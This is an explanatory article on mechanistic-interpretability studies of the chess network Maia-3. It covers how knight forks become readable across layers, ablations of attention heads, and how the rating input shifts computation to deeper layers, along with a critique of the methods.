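Litman studied the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, the smallest in the main series. Monroe and colleagues gave it eight layers and residual-stream vectors of 256 numbers. With 32 numbers per head, that makes eight heads per layer and 64 in all. Litman set the rating input to 2700, so the network imitated very strong players.

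### When a fork becomes readable

*Fork around and find out* (Litman, 2026), the first post of the series, considers only knight forks of the king and queen. The opponent has to answer the check, and the knight takes the queen on the next move. Litman also required that the knight land on an empty square where no enemy piece could immediately take it. He collected 500 such forks by searching thousands of Lichess games. In his main example, a black knight jumps from e4 to f2 and attacks White's king on h1 and queen on d3.

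To see how the fork's score develops, Litman used the logit lens, the method with which Sandmann and colleagues read Leela's choice of move after each layer. Maia-3 scores a move from the vectors on its start square $f$ and its destination $t$. At readout point $r$, the lens therefore gives the logit

$$\ell^{(r)}_{f \to t} = \frac{\big(x^{(r)}_f W_F\big) \cdot \big(x^{(r)}_t W_T\big)}{\sqrt{256}},$$

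where $W_F$ and $W_T$ are the matrices that the network normally applies to its final vectors. Litman took 18 readings per position: one of the input, one after each attention step and each MLP step, and one of the final output.

As in Leela, the network may already have computed the move by a layer where the score is low. The information may still be on other squares or, as Litman notes, in directions that the output module does not read.

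For each fork, Litman recorded the first reading at which its logit exceeded 2.5. In 92% of the positions, this happened right after the attention step of layer 5. This is plausible because a fork involves several squares and only attention moves information between them. A few forks crossed the threshold as early as layer 1. In one of these, a pawn, a bishop and a rook all protected the landing square, and Litman suspects that early layers already favour well-protected squares.

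Litman calls the threshold of 2.5 somewhat arbitrary, and it affects the comparisons that follow. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logits of two moves. One rises from 1 to 4 and crosses the threshold, while the other rises from −1 to 2 and doesn't. A move with a lower logit can therefore cross later even if layer 5 adds just as much to it. In a later paper, he used 75% of each move's own final logit instead, which partly corrects this problem.

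### A knight-shaped map

Head 5 in layer 5 (L5H5) has an attention map shaped like a knight's moves. In the example position, the knight's square gives 23.8% of its attention to the landing square, far more than in any other head in the layer. Litman calculates that this is 15 times the 1.6% each square would get if the head spread its attention evenly over the board.

But an even spread is a weak comparison for a head whose attention follows knight moves. A knight on e4 can reach eight squares, so a head that divided its attention equally among them would give f2 12.5%. The knight-move pattern explains most of the excess over an even spread, and only the remaining factor of about two could reflect anything special about this move.

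The head's attention from the landing square to the two forked pieces also depends mainly on geometry. Maia-3's geometric bias adds 3.05 to the attention score for the queen's square and 3.39 for the king's, while the query-key products add only 0.62 and 1.45. Because these biases change fairly little between positions, the attention map might look much the same when there is no fork.

### Removing one threat at a time

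A fork that wins the queen is nearly always the best move on the board, so layer 5 might be where Maia-3 selects its best move, whether or not that move is a fork. As a first control, Litman ran the logit lens on the second-best move in each position. Only about 18% of these moves first crossed the threshold after attention layer 5, and the rest were spread widely over the other layers. This is evidence against layer 5 being where Maia-3 selects moves in general, although second-best moves also cross later because their scores are lower.

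He then edited the boards. Deleting the enemy queen leaves a knight move that only gives check. Moving the enemy king leaves one that only attacks the queen. The king's new square had to be legal, could not defend the landing square, and could not leave the knight's move giving check, even by opening a line for another piece. With both edits, the knight attacks neither piece. The share of positions that first crossed the threshold after attention layer 5 was:

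| | Knight attacks the king | Knight does not attack the king |
|---|---|---|
| **Knight attacks the queen** | 92% | 32% |
| **Knight does not attack the queen** | about 70% | 6% |

The high figure for checks alone surprised Litman. In the example position, the move is still excellent without the queen because it is checkmate, but most of the cases need another explanation. The check remained Maia-3's top move in only 172 of the 500 edited positions (34%). So in more than a third of the positions, layer 5 lifted a check over the threshold even though Maia-3 preferred another move. At this stage, Litman thought that layer 5 probably resolves forcing moves, which demand an immediate answer, and that the fork is the clearest example.

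The queen attacks were less concentrated. About 29% of them crossed one layer later, nearly as many as the 32% at layer 5.

Deleting a piece usually changes more than the property under test. Deleting the queen, for example, also changes the material balance. Moving the queen to a square that the knight doesn't attack would leave the material unchanged and test the check alone more cleanly. Moving the king changes the king's safety as well as the fork.

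Missing history is less of a problem for edited boards in Maia-3 than in Leela. Like Leela, Maia-3 normally takes seven earlier boards as input, but Monroe and colleagues fill a missing history with copies of the earliest available board. They also trained Maia-3 on such inputs by hiding random amounts of history in 5% of training cases, so an edited board without a history is a fairly ordinary input.

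### Is a fork more than the sum of its parts?

Litman also used the four boards to ask whether Maia-3 treats a fork as a concept of its own or just as a check plus an attack on the queen. Write $F$ for the knight move's logit on the original board, $C$ for the board with only the check, $Q$ for the board with only the queen attack, and $N$ for the board with neither. The interaction term is

$$I = F - C - Q + N.$$

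Suppose the knight move has a logit of 1 when it attacks neither piece, a check adds 2, and a queen attack adds 1. If the effects add up, $F = 4$, $C = 3$, $Q = 2$ and $N = 1$, so $I = 0$. A positive $I$ means the fork's logit is higher than adding the two separate effects would give.

The fourth board is necessary because the sum of the logits for the two separate threats counts the move's basic score twice. In the example above, that sum is 5 and the fork's logit is 4. In the comments on an earlier post, *Watch a chess transformer think*, Litman described comparing the fork's logit with this sum and finding them roughly equal.

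The interaction $I$ stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits only at the end. Litman had expected it to be positive, reasoning that forks are rare and important enough for a network to represent them separately. He concluded instead that Maia-3 mostly assembles forks from their parts, but was unsure whether the final rise meant anything.

Maia-3 computes a move's logit as a product of two vectors, which could produce such a rise without a separate fork feature. For example, if each square's vector is a single number that starts at 1, and a check and a queen attack each add 1 to both the start and destination squares, the logit is 1 × 1 = 1 with neither threat, 2 × 2 = 4 with one, and 3 × 3 = 9 with both. This gives $I = 9 - 4 - 4 + 1 = 2$, even though the two signals were only added together in the residual stream. A positive interaction in the logits is therefore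 weak evidence for a separate fork feature.

Litman has since reopened the question because of results from the 23M version of Maia-3. In that model, changing the rating input affects the depth of the computation for a fork more than its effects on the fork's two parts would suggest. He thinks sparse features could help settle the question.

### Silencing head 5

The only evidence so far that L5H5 produces the jump is that its attention map looks right and it sits in the right layer. To test whether it does, Litman silenced each of the eight heads in layer 5 in turn, on 100 forks. He subtracted exactly what the head adds to the residual stream, then reran the later layers.

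| | L5H5 silent | Any other head in layer 5 silent |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the fork's logit | 2.94 | at most 0.14 |
| Fork no longer the top move | 62 of 100 | at most 11 of 100 |

If the other moves' logits stayed the same, a fall of 2.94 in a fork's logit would lower its probability from 80% to about 17%. The count of top moves shows that the fall was not just a shift shared by all moves.

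In his announcement of chessformer_lens, his software library for this kind of work, Litman gives the fall as 2.78 logits. He does not explain the difference of 0.16, but chance could easily account for it. The effect had a standard deviation of 1.27 across positions, so the average over 100 positions has a standard error of about 0.13, and two independent samples of this size would often differ by that much.

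The sweep shows that L5H5 matters far more than the other heads in its layer, but it did not compare L5H5 with the 56 heads in other layers. A head in layer 2 might mark valuable pieces for L5H5 to use, in which case the forks would depend on both. Litman later swept all 64 heads on 300 knight forks, and L5H5 again had by far the largest effect. L5H5 is therefore the most important single head for these moves, although the sweep could have missed backup heads.

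Subtracting a head's whole output is zero ablation, so part of the damage could come from losing the constant part of that output. Mean ablation would keep that part and show how much of the 2.94 logits depends on the position.

### Forks or knight moves

The fork was also a knight move in every position tested, which Litman identified as the main remaining confound. The second-best moves could involve any piece, but the edited boards all kept the same knight move. L5H5 might therefore respond to knight moves, or to good knight moves, rather than to forks.

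The first follow-up tests supported this suspicion. A strong knight move that wasn't a fork still depended on L5H5, but a quiet knight move in the opening and a pawn's fork of the king and queen did not.

Litman then repeated the ablation on larger samples. For 250 pawn forks, silencing L5H5 raised the forking move's logit by 0.10 on average, compared with a fall of almost 3 for knight forks. Litman also swept all heads on 300 pawn forks and found no single dominant head. These results rule out a general fork detector.

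To find out which knight moves L5H5 supports, he sorted them by how Maia-3 ranked them and by whether they created a new attack. A good move was Maia-3's top choice, and a bad one was outside its top ten with a probability of at most 2%. An attacking move created a new threat to a piece that was undefended or worth more than the knight, while a quiet move created no new attack. He left out captures, promotions, checks and blunders.

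| Knight move | Change in its logit with L5H5 silent |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
| Good, attacking | −0.67 |
| Good, quiet | −0.30 |
| Bad, attacking | +0.27 |
| Bad, quiet | +0.78 |

A negative number means the head normally supports the move, and a positive number means it suppresses the move. Bad quiet moves, such as taking a knight away from a strong central square for no reason, rose almost three times as much as bad attacking moves. Litman calls these quiet moves pointless and now describes L5H5 as a "knight move auditor" whose most distinctive function is to suppress them.

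He also tested attacks that look threatening but achieve little, for instance because another piece defends the target, using 400 for each kind of target. Silencing L5H5 raised the logits of such attacks on queens by 0.56 and on rooks by 0.13. It hardly changed the logits of attacks on bishops (−0.01) and lowered those of attacks on pawns by 0.11. If the head simply rewarded attacks on valuable pieces, the order should have been reversed. In one position where a knight move did gain time by attacking the queen, silencing the head lowered the move's logit by 1.13.

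### How well the new description fits

The contrast between good and bad moves is less impressive than it looks, because Litman sorted the moves by Maia-3's own ranking, which L5H5 helps determine. Suppose a move's logit is the sum of two contributions, one from L5H5 and one from the rest of the network, each +1 or −1 at random. L5H5 must then have contributed +1 to every move with the highest logit, 2, and −1 to every move with the lowest, −2. The head would seem to support good moves and suppress bad ones, even though its contributions were random.

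Sorting the moves with an independent engine such as Stockfish would avoid this. Measuring the same contrast for other heads would show how much of it comes from the sorting alone. The tests with empty threats are better evidence, because Litman chose those moves by what they attacked and whether the threat was real.

"Suppression" also describes only part of what the head does. Its largest measured effect is its support for forks, at 2.78 logits, compared with 0.78 for suppressing pointless moves. Suppression may well happen more often, because pointless knight moves are available in far more positions than forks. But the figures fit at least as well with a broader description, in which L5H5 adjusts the scores of knight moves according to what they achieve.

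Whether the head appears to support or suppress a move also depends partly on the ablation method. Suppose that silencing L5H5 raises the logit of an average knight move by 0.5. If mean ablation left this average effect in place, the change for bad attacking moves would be about 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.23, and the head would appear to support them. The order of the four groups would stay the same, so it is more reliable than the signs.

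It is also unclear how L5H5 distinguishes real threats from empty ones. Litman's evidence shows that the head affects the scores, but earlier layers may evaluate the threat while L5H5 only carries the result between the squares of the move. A researcher could investigate this with activation patching, by taking two positions that differ only in whether a piece defends the target, inserting earlier activations from one into the other, and seeing which of them change L5H5's output.

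Litman has not tested whether the head's effect depends on its knight-shaped bias or on its query-key scores. The shape alone is weak evidence, because he mentions a bishop-shaped bias elsewhere in the network that is unrelated to where bishop moves become readable. One could replace L5H5's bias with a flat one, leave its query-key scores unchanged, and measure the forks again. If the logits fell by nearly as much as in the full ablation, the knight-shaped bias would be essential to the head's effect.

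### Repeating the study

The series appeared without peer review, and Litman describes it as his first experiment in this field. A reader of *Watch a chess transformer think* reported that the link to the original code no longer worked. Litman then released chessformer_lens in August 2026, which other researchers can use to check his work. The tool records activations, applies the logit lens, silences heads, and separates the geometric bias from the query-key scores. It includes an interactive app, plotting tools and notebook widgets, but so far supports only Maia-3.

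Litman also provides a small notebook that repeats the fork experiment on a few positions. Another demonstration, *chessformer_lens app demo*, uses a famous queen sacrifice by the nineteenth-century player Paul Morphy. Silencing one of the 128 heads in the 23M version removes the network's preference for the sacrifice. This result can suggest a hypothesis, but a single position is weak evidence of what the head does in general.

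A repeat should also include forks that players missed. Litman took his forks from games in which someone played them, so his sample probably contains too few that people overlook. Maia-3 imitates human play, so it may handle a fork that most players overlook quite differently. Games in which a fork was available but the player chose another move would provide these cases.

Using a larger network would be the most important change. Litman found that knight forks in the 23M version depend on several heads, including L2H8, L5H2 and L7H12, rather than mainly on one. L5H5's dominance in the 5M version may therefore not carry over even to another network of the same design.

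## Repeating the head sweep while one input changes: playing strength in Maia-3

In the 23M version of Maia-3, several heads contribute to knight forks, and how much each one matters depends on the rating in the network's input. Litman showed this in September 2026 by silencing each head in turn at one rating, then repeating the sweep at the next. Changing the rating alone would not show where in the network its effect arises, and a single sweep would cover only one rating.

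### A difference of differences

Suppose that silencing a head has these effects on a fork's logit (the numbers are invented):

| | Head working | Head silent | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 700 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rating 2500 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Effect of the rating | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The higher rating adds 3.0 to the logit when the head works, but only 1.5 when it is silent. Half of the increase therefore depends on this head. Subtracting along the rows or down the columns gives the same 1.5, known as the difference in differences:

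$$D_h = \Delta_h(2500) - \Delta_h(700).$$

A second head might have an effect of 2.0 at both ratings. In a sweep at 2500 it would look as important as the first, but its $D_h$ would be 0, so it would not contribute to the increase.

$D_h$ can be large even if the head's output is the same at both ratings. A move's logit is the product of a start vector and a destination vector, so if a head always adds 1 to the first and other parts of the network raise the second from 1 to 3, the head's effect grows from 1 to 3. To check for this, a researcher could insert the head's output at 700 into the run at 2500. If the fork's logit barely moves, the change in the head's effect comes from other parts of the network.

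Researchers have also repeated sweeps over the course of training. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports silencing each of the 16 heads of a small transformer before, during and after a sudden improvement on its task. Before the improvement, no head's removal raised the loss by more than 0.02 nats, but midway through it, removing one head raised the loss by 1.41 nats. Training had changed the weights between those sweeps, whereas Maia-3's weights stay fixed, so only the rating can cause a difference between its sweeps.

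### How the rating enters the network

Monroe and colleagues gave Maia-3 two learned vectors of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. Any rating $k$ becomes a mixture of them:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000 - k}{5000}.$$

The weak vector makes up 86% of the blend at a rating of 700 and 50% at 2500. Each 100-point step moves the input the same distance along a straight line. The network attaches two of these blended vectors, one for the player to move and one for the opponent, to each of the 64 tokens.

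Monroe and colleagues sampled training games so that all rating levels appeared about equally often, using 20 bins from 600 to 2600 and two more for players outside that range. Training therefore covered all the ratings in Litman's sweep, unlike a fractional value in an on-off plane. Some pairings of rating and position may still be unusual, such as a rating of 700 in a position that only strong players reach.

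CSSLab's official code, *Maia-3*, lets users change the two players' ratings together or separately. Litman doesn't state in his paper which he did. If he changed only the mover's rating, the two players would differ greatly in strength at the ends of his range, and part of the effect could come from that mismatch.

The rating is also a much broader input than a castling right. It has no "off" setting, and it affects every aspect of the play that the network imitates. The rating causes any difference between the results at 700 and 2500, but that difference may not come from skill at forks in particular.

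### The causal centre of mass

Litman searched Lichess games for 500 forks each by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. Every fork attacked the king and queen, captured nothing and landed on an adequately defended square. He left out forks by queens, which usually lead only to a trade of queens, and forks by kings, which are rare. Silencing each of the 128 heads at 19 ratings, from 700 to 2500, in 2,000 positions takes about 4.9 million runs.

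To summarise each sweep, he used the absolute change in the fork's logit as a head's "causal mass" and calculated the average layer, weighted by mass:

$$\text{COM}(k) = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{7} l \, M_l(k)}{\sum_{l=0}^{7} M_l(k)}, \qquad M_l(k) = \sum_{h} |\Delta_{l,h}(k)|.$$

The main results use only positions where the fork is Maia-3's top move at every rating, so the measured move is always the one the network would play. The last column is calculated from Litman's figures for the single steps.

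| Forking piece | Positions | Shift from 700 to 2500, in layers | Share of the shift by 1200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.519 ± 0.040 | 74% |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.547 ± 0.040 | 52% |
| Knight | 368 | +0.880 ± 0.028 | 63% |
| Rook | 238 | +0.522 ± 0.041 | 62% |

The average centre moved deeper at all 18 steps for all four pieces. Restricting the sample to forks that Maia-3 prefers even at 700 favours easy ones, but this seems to matter little, since the shift across all 500 knight forks was +0.850.

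To test significance, Litman shuffled the rating labels within each position 1,000 times. The shuffled shifts never matched the real ones (p < 0.001). This rules out chance but little else, because any consistent dependence on the rating would pass the test. The 18 rising steps are also not independent confirmations, because the network's output changes smoothly with its input and a trend usually continues from one step to the next.

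Most of the change in depth happens at ratings that chess players would call weak. For knights, raising the rating input from 700 to 800 moves the centre 0.169 layers deeper, while raising it from 2400 to 2500 moves it only 0.013 layers deeper.

### Other moves deepen too

Confidence could be a simple explanation. Maia-3 assigns higher probability to strong moves at higher ratings, and more probable moves might depend on later layers. Litman tested this with moves that become less likely as the rating rises. He selected them once, at a rating of 1500, on the same boards as the forks, and then ran the sweeps at all ratings.

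The probability of the best alternative to the fork fell from 0.13–0.15 at a rating of 700 to 0.06–0.09 at 2500, but its centre still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper, depending on the piece. Blunders that leave a piece free to take lost a third of their probability in the bishop positions and more than half in the others, yet their centres moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Even the centres of quiet moves moved deeper. Growing confidence in a move therefore can't explain why its centre deepens.

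The part of the shift that all moves share may have less interesting explanations. Late heads might add a larger constant to every logit at high ratings, which would deepen each move's centre without changing the policy. The ablation method could also contribute, because Litman subtracts a head's whole output, including any part that depends only on the rating. Replacing each head's output with its average *at that rating* would remove this part from the comparison, and measuring logit differences between moves would remove the shared constant.

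Litman next looked for kinds of move that deepen more than others. He took 350 Lichess puzzles for each of 13 themes and subtracted the shift of the best other move in the same position from that of the solution:

| Theme | Extra shift, in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen (own sample of 500) | +0.513 |
| Smothered mate (mate by a knight) | +0.300 |
| Discovered attack | +0.279 |
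| Undefended piece | +0.235 |
| Mate in one | +0.154 |
| Mate in two | +0.098 |
| Mate in three | +0.115 |
| Long solution without mate | +0.097 |
| Sacrifice | +0.012 |

Only the figure for sacrifices is indistinguishable from zero. The confidence intervals for the three mates overlap, so a longer solution doesn't go with a larger shift. Litman concludes that difficulty does not predict the shift, but length is only a rough substitute for difficulty. Lichess's puzzle ratings, which are based on how players do on each puzzle, would allow a more direct test.

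Litman points out that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, and that the centre likewise moves deeper as playing strength rises. But a layer doesn't correspond to a move of look-ahead, and the puzzle results contain no evidence that the model uses the extra depth to calculate longer lines.

Litman also ran a check that needs no ablation, using the logit lens to find the first reading at which a fork's logit exceeds 75% of its final value. This point also moves later as the rating rises, almost without exception. Like the centre of mass, the check has the weakness of measuring early layers relative to a total. Suppose the logit is 3 after layer 4 at both a low and a high rating, but ends at 3.5 at the low rating and 6 at the high one. The thresholds are then about 2.6 and 4.5, so the crossing moves to a later layer even though nothing up to layer 4 has changed.

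### Which heads grow

The results for individual heads are clearer than the average. Silencing L2H8 lowers a fork's logit by about 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating and for all four pieces. Because the total mass grows with rating, this head's share of it shrinks. For knight forks, the contributions of L5H2 and L7H12 grow four- to eightfold, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total mass.

These two heads may be enough to produce most of the shift for knights. Take a total mass of 100 at 2500, of which L5H2 and L7H12 have 15 each. Suppose that they had a sixth of that at 700, and that the other heads have a mass of 70 at both ratings, centred on layer 3. The centres are then

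$$\frac{70 \times 3 + 2.5 \times 5 + 2.5 \times 7}{75} = 3.2, \qquad \frac{70 \times 3 + 15 \times 5 + 15 \times 7}{100} = 3.9.$$

The centre deepens by 0.7 layers, although no early head has changed. For rook forks, the centre moves from 3.13 to 3.63, and only 15% more mass in the last layer would be enough to produce that shift. Litman's data on single heads fit the paper's title, which refers to recruiting deeper layers, better than his phrase "depth migration", which suggests that a computation moves from early layers to later ones.

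Litman also drew the three heads' attention maps for one position from Maia-3's games against itself, at a rating of 2400. L2H8 attends to valuable pieces that stand near each other on diagonals, and does so in much the same way in every position. L5H2 follows the knight's move. Its strongest weights run from a valuable piece to a square where a knight could fork that piece and another. L7H12's map looks similar but more diffuse. As a first attempt at an interpretation, Litman suggests that L2H8 supplies basic information, such as where the forkable pieces are, and that the later heads add calculations specific to knights.

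The maps suggest what the heads might do but not why the effects of two of them grow with rating. Explaining that would require comparing each head's maps and outputs at 700 and 2500. If L5H2 already attends to forking squares at 700, the rating probably changes what the head copies or what later layers do with it.

### What the centre of mass hides

If all eight layers had the same mass, the centre would be (0 + 1 + … + 7)/8 = 3.5. The centre for rook forks passes this value at a rating of about 1500 and always stays within 0.4 of it. A value near 3.5 could mean that the mass is spread equally across the layers, concentrated in the middle layers, or split between the first and last layers.

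Small stray effects also pull the centre towards 3.5, because absolute values can't cancel. If one head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and the other 127 heads have effects of 0.02 each, the centre is 3.2, although the only head that matters is in layer 2. The grid of single heads, which Litman also reports, doesn't have this problem.

Using absolute values is a more serious problem for the blunders, because a late head that suppresses a move deepens the centre as much as one that supports it. At higher ratings, we might expect late heads to suppress moves that leave a piece undefended, which would produce the falling probability and deeper centre that Litman observed. The centre could then deepen for forks because late heads support them, and for blunders because late heads suppress them. Calculating separate centres for supporting and suppressing effects would show whether this happens.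 Litman names the role of suppressing heads as an open question.

### Is a knight fork more than its parts?

Litman edited the fork positions, much as in his earlier study, so that the same move only gave check or only attacked the queen. For knights, the centre moved 0.864 layers deeper for the fork, 0.400 for the check and 0.342 for the queen attack. The fork's shift is larger than the other two combined (0.742), which he takes as consistent with a fork being more than a check plus a queen attack.

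The sum counts the shift that all moves share twice, so a correct comparison adds it back once, using the formula $F - C - Q + N$ from Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*. This needs the shift for a board on which the knight attacks neither piece, which the later paper doesn't report. The best alternative move can serve as a rough substitute:

| Forking piece | Fork | Check plus queen attack | Fork minus parts | Best alternative | With the shared shift added back |
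|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 0.533 | 0.467 | +0.07 | 0.23 | +0.30 |
| Knight | 0.864 | 0.742 | +0.12 | 0.29 | +0.41 |
| Rook | 0.516 | 0.629 | −0.11 | 0.26 | +0.15 |

The correction strengthens Litman's claim. The knight fork's excess over its parts more than triples, and the rook fork, which had seemed to be less than its parts, now exceeds them too.

An excess in depth still doesn't show that Maia-3 has a separate feature for forks. Suppose a late head lowers the logit of a plain knight move by 1, and a check and a queen attack each raise the head's contribution by 1. Its effects on the four boards are −1 for neither threat, 0 for either one alone and +1 for the fork, so the effects of the two threats simply add. But causal mass uses absolute values, so the masses are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the formula gives an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* describes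 a head like this in the 5M version, L5H5, which supports forks and suppresses aimless knight moves. Repeating the calculation with signed effects, head by head, would avoid the problem.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

The growth of the late heads does not show whether, at low ratings, the network fails to register the relevant facts about the board or registers them without their affecting the move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this question in Maia-3's predecessor, Maia-2, which sorts ratings into 11 categories. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and switches to the best move as the rating rises.

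They first trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and a typical concept's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. They then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into moves, with a separate copy for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new layers only on activations from the highest rating, the share still reached 80.0%.

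The information needed for the better move was therefore present at low ratings, in a form that a single layer could use. From the second rating band upwards, the retrained layers did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts, so the retraining had not simply improved play in general.

Maia-2's design makes the steady probe accuracy less surprising. A convolutional network processes the board first, and the rating enters only afterwards, through the attention queries, so many facts about the board could already be encoded before the rating affects anything. In Maia-3 the rating is part of every token from the start, so the same probes would be a harder test there. As Jiao and colleagues acknowledge, a successful repair at the output layer doesn't show that the rating normally acts there.

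The Maia-2 results fit a network in which early layers extract the same information at every rating and later parts use it differently. Maia-3 shows a similar pattern, since the effect of L2H8 stays steady across ratings while the effects of L5H2 and L7H12 grow. But Maia-2 has only two transformer blocks, so its results can't confirm a shift across eight layers. A closer test would probe Maia-3's middle layers for available forks at ratings of 700 and 2500.

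### A head located at one rating

In the 23M network, a sweep at a low rating would show L2H8 as an important carrier of knight forks, while L5H2 and L7H12 would have a small fraction of the effect they have at 2500. Sweeps at the low rating and at 2500 would each be correct for that rating, but a researcher who ran only the first could easily dismiss the two later heads. Running only the second might lead them to underrate L2H8, which contributes as much at 2500 as at the low rating but makes up a smaller share of the total.

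This also affects the account of L5H5 in the 5M version, because Litman tested that head only for high-level play. His initial results suggest that the centre also moves to deeper layers as the rating rises in the 5M and 79M versions, so a head in layer 5 might well matter less at a rating of 1000. It would take only 64 ablations per position to test whether L5H5 still dominates knight forks or suppresses aimless moves at that rating.

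The layer where a head has the most effect can also change with other kinds of input. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports that one head position in a network for tabular data had a similar peak effect on two tasks, but in different layers. The peak layer also depended on the method of intervention. On one task, silencing the head in that position had the largest effect in layer 0, while patching it had the largest effect in layer 6.

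The evidence from Maia-3 comes from one author, who built the software, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Nearly all of it concerns one size of network. He has published a notebook for repeating the sweeps. The most useful repetition would change the mover's and the opponent's ratings separately, record whether each effect is positive or negative, and replace each head's output with its average at the same rating. If the effects of L5H2 and L7H12 still grew several-fold, neither a shared constant in their output nor a mismatch between the players could explain the growth.
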